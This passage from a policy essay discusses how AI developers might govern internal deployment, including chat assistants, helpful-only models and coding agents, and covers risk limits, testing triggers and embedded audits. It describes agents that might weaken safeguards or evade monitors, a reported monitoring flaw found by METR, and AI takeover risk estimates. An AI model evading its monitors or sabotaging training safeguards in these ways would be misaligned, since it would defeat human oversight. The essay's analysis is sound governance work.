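One proposal would give staff and selected government agencies a description of the model's abilities and safety tests before internal use began. The public would get only an outline of the company's safety procedures, partly to avoid intensifying competition between developers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) groups the information developers should disclose into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. It emphasizes "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing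 training data and evaluating other models.

### One company, three uses

Suppose a company with 3,000 employees has a new model that it hopes to release in three months. Until then, it wants to offer a chat assistant to all staff, give a helpful-only version to 50 safety researchers, and run coding agents that can change its training systems. The table compares each use with the conditions under which lower protection is easiest to defend.

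| Condition | Chat assistant | Helpful-only model | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk falls on those who accept it | Mostly | No | No |
| They understand it and can refuse | Yes, if use is optional | Researchers can, outsiders cannot | Engineers can, outsiders cannot |
| They gain enough from it | Yes | Outsiders may gain better safeguards | Outsiders may gain little |
| Monitoring tracks the harm | Partly | Partly | Partly, and perhaps too late |
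| Outsiders keep full protection | Yes, if weapons filters stay on | Only with isolation and strict access | Only with extra controls |

The chat assistant answers questions and drafts text, but it cannot use tools or read customer records. Its users bear most of the risk from problems such as poor medical advice or distressing content. The company could therefore drop some warnings and overcautious filters for staff, such as a filter that interrupts a lawyer reading about a violent crime. It would have to tell staff what it had removed, let them use the version with full safeguards, and give them a way to report problems.

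The assistant should keep the filters that stop it from helping with weapons, because the victims would be other people and hardly any staff need such help. If the company later connected the assistant to customer records, customers would share the risk and the company would have to reassess that risk.

Researchers using the helpful-only model may see unpleasant material, but the serious danger is to outsiders if a researcher misuses the model or someone steals it. The company can drop the refusal training and the filters that would interfere with each project, but it would have to replace them with careful vetting, permission that expires, isolated computers, and full records that someone outside the research team reviews.

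The number of people with access also has to stay small. If one vetted employee in a million would misuse the model, the chance of including such a person is 0.005% for a group of 50 and 0.3% for all 3,000 staff. Maheshwari and colleagues want companies to tell regulators roughly how many people can use versions with weaker filters, which would let regulators see if this number grows.

Engineers start the coding agents, but the company and outsiders bear nearly all the risk. An agent might damage the training systems, weaken the next model's safeguards or break into another firm's computers. Suppose 400 engineers each start 20 runs a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 2 million runs. If one run in 100,000 harmed outsiders, there would be 20 incidents a year. If the company expected the public version to cause only one a year, its internal controls would have to prevent 95% of those 20 to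 protect outsiders equally well.

For these agents, the company could drop the usage limits it sets for customers and perhaps the filters that block routine security work on its own code. It would have to keep every safeguard that restrains the agents and add some that a public chatbot does not need, such as narrow permissions, isolation from outside networks, live monitoring that can stop a run, and a second person's approval for changes to training systems. The company would need all of these safeguards even if it vetted the engineers.

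This company would face different rules under the other three positions. Requiring identical safeguards for staff and the public would rule out the helpful-only model. Lighter internal rules might let the coding agents start as soon as the engineers had passed background checks. A waiting period for AI research would delay the agents but might not affect the chat assistant. Annawang's version of the waiting period would let the 50 researchers start safety testing immediately.

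### Setting a limit without a unit

The 95% figure depends on invented rates, and a regulator would need real ones. The AI Futures Project suggests having outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI. The government would then set a maximum risk, for example 1% a month.

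At that limit of 1% a month, one company would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and three companies together would have a 30% chance. The AI Futures Project itself calls the limit "enormously high". It works out to about one in 73,000 per hour, while US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group chose 1% as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. The group assumes that unrestrained development would carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover and that regulation could reduce this to about 40%.

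These estimates would be personal judgements, unlike dosimeter readings. Companies would press the assessors for lower numbers, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

Some substitutes are easier to verify. An auditor can check how a company divides its computing power, and the AI Futures Project gives the example of requiring at least 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research. An auditor can also check a model's age, but an old model with wide permissions may be more dangerous than a new one on an isolated machine. Kwon and Casper describe a similar trade-off between rules based on what a system does, which are better aimed but rely on companies' own reports, and mechanical thresholds, which are easier to check but may cover the wrong systems.

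A regulator could also measure how well the safeguards work. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest reporting what share of known bad behaviour a monitor catches, how often it raises false alarms, and how often a model defeats the controls when testers tell it to. These figures can show whether a company's protection is improving, though they do not add up to a measure of total risk. For the coding agents, a regulator could require the safeguards to reach a minimum success rate before the first run.

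### Models that change every week

Tying tests to events can be more reliable than scheduling them by date. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as an illustration rather than a recommendation, has the developer run quick tests at several points, including at each doubling of effective computing power and before new teams get access, the model gets new tools, or it runs significant internal operations. The hypothetical company would therefore have to test its coding agents before connecting them to the training systems, even if the model had not changed.

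Many small changes might still fail to set off any trigger, so Maheshwari and colleagues add quarterly reports. If a change or incident undermines the safety case, the developer should update it within 14 days. A binding rule would also need to specify whether staff could keep using the model during those two weeks.

Under annawang's proposal, a developer would start the waiting period by giving an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact version it wanted to use. With a new version every week and a 10-day wait, staff would always have a version between 10 and 17 days old, while training continued. But the safety testers would have to examine a new version every week and might not keep up.

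Requirements may be more practical if they focus on the controls and procedures around a model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) concludes that audits of a model go out of date quickly, while audits of access controls, logging and incident response last longer, and audits of decision-making procedures last longest. But an audit of the logging system would not show whether a new version of the model has learned to evade its monitors, so the model still needs its own tests.

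### Effects on testing and safety research

Strict rules for a developer's own staff could encourage it to move risky tests to an outside partner or another country. The UK AI Security Institute's experience shows that an outside tester's agents can also endanger strangers. If the rules applied to the model instead, anyone testing it for the developer would need equivalent protections. This would cover outside partners in the same country, but covering tests abroad would require international agreement, which the AI Futures Project sees as the next step after domestic rules.

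Rules could also slow the research that makes models safer. An exemption for research would help, but Kwon and Casper warn that companies could exploit a broad exemption, while a narrow one would burden legitimate work. The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators can reliably tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. It would have companies publish, with limited exceptions, the code and results of research done with computing power reserved for safety. A company would then gain little by disguising commercial work as safety research, because its rivals could read it. But researchers might avoid using the company's newest methods, which would make their results less relevant.

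The waiting period also needs an exception for emergencies. In annawang's plan, an auditor could approve early use of one named version, such as a corrected model that could counter a harmful one, to deal with a specific incident. The body that set the waiting period would later confirm or revoke the approval.

Weak safeguards can also delay research. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

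### Outside review and audit

A company that writes and approves its own safety case has a conflict of interest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of employees who do the same kind of risk assessment. Regulators of nuclear power, banking and food already use on-site inspections.

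METR's three-week review at Anthropic shows the value of this access. METR found that changing a single setting could cause the company's systems to misclassify agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. It said this flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The later investigation at OpenAI was more restricted because the evaluators could not question the model involved or directly examine data from the company's infrastructure.

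Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously and cover agent monitoring, agent permissions and model alignment. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were just embarrassing. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government if that failed. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's commitment is to an ongoing arrangement.

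Companies can withdraw from voluntary arrangements. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that would let a developer leave an assessment before the evaluators published their findings, which would defeat much of the assessment's purpose.

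Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's safety framework rules. But a yearly audit is slow for models that change weekly, and the developer chooses the auditor.

Internal auditors could check more often than outside reviewers. Gomez and colleagues describe an audit team that reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. Internal audits expose fewer secrets to outsiders, but employees may find it harder to be independent. Their audits could supplement an outside review but not replace it.

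Outsiders would need to review the safety case and test the controls before the hypothetical company's coding agents first got access to the training systems. The evaluators that Charnock and colleagues propose could report a problem but could not stop internal use. The board that Stix and colleagues propose could stop it, and could use the evaluators' findings to decide whether to do so.
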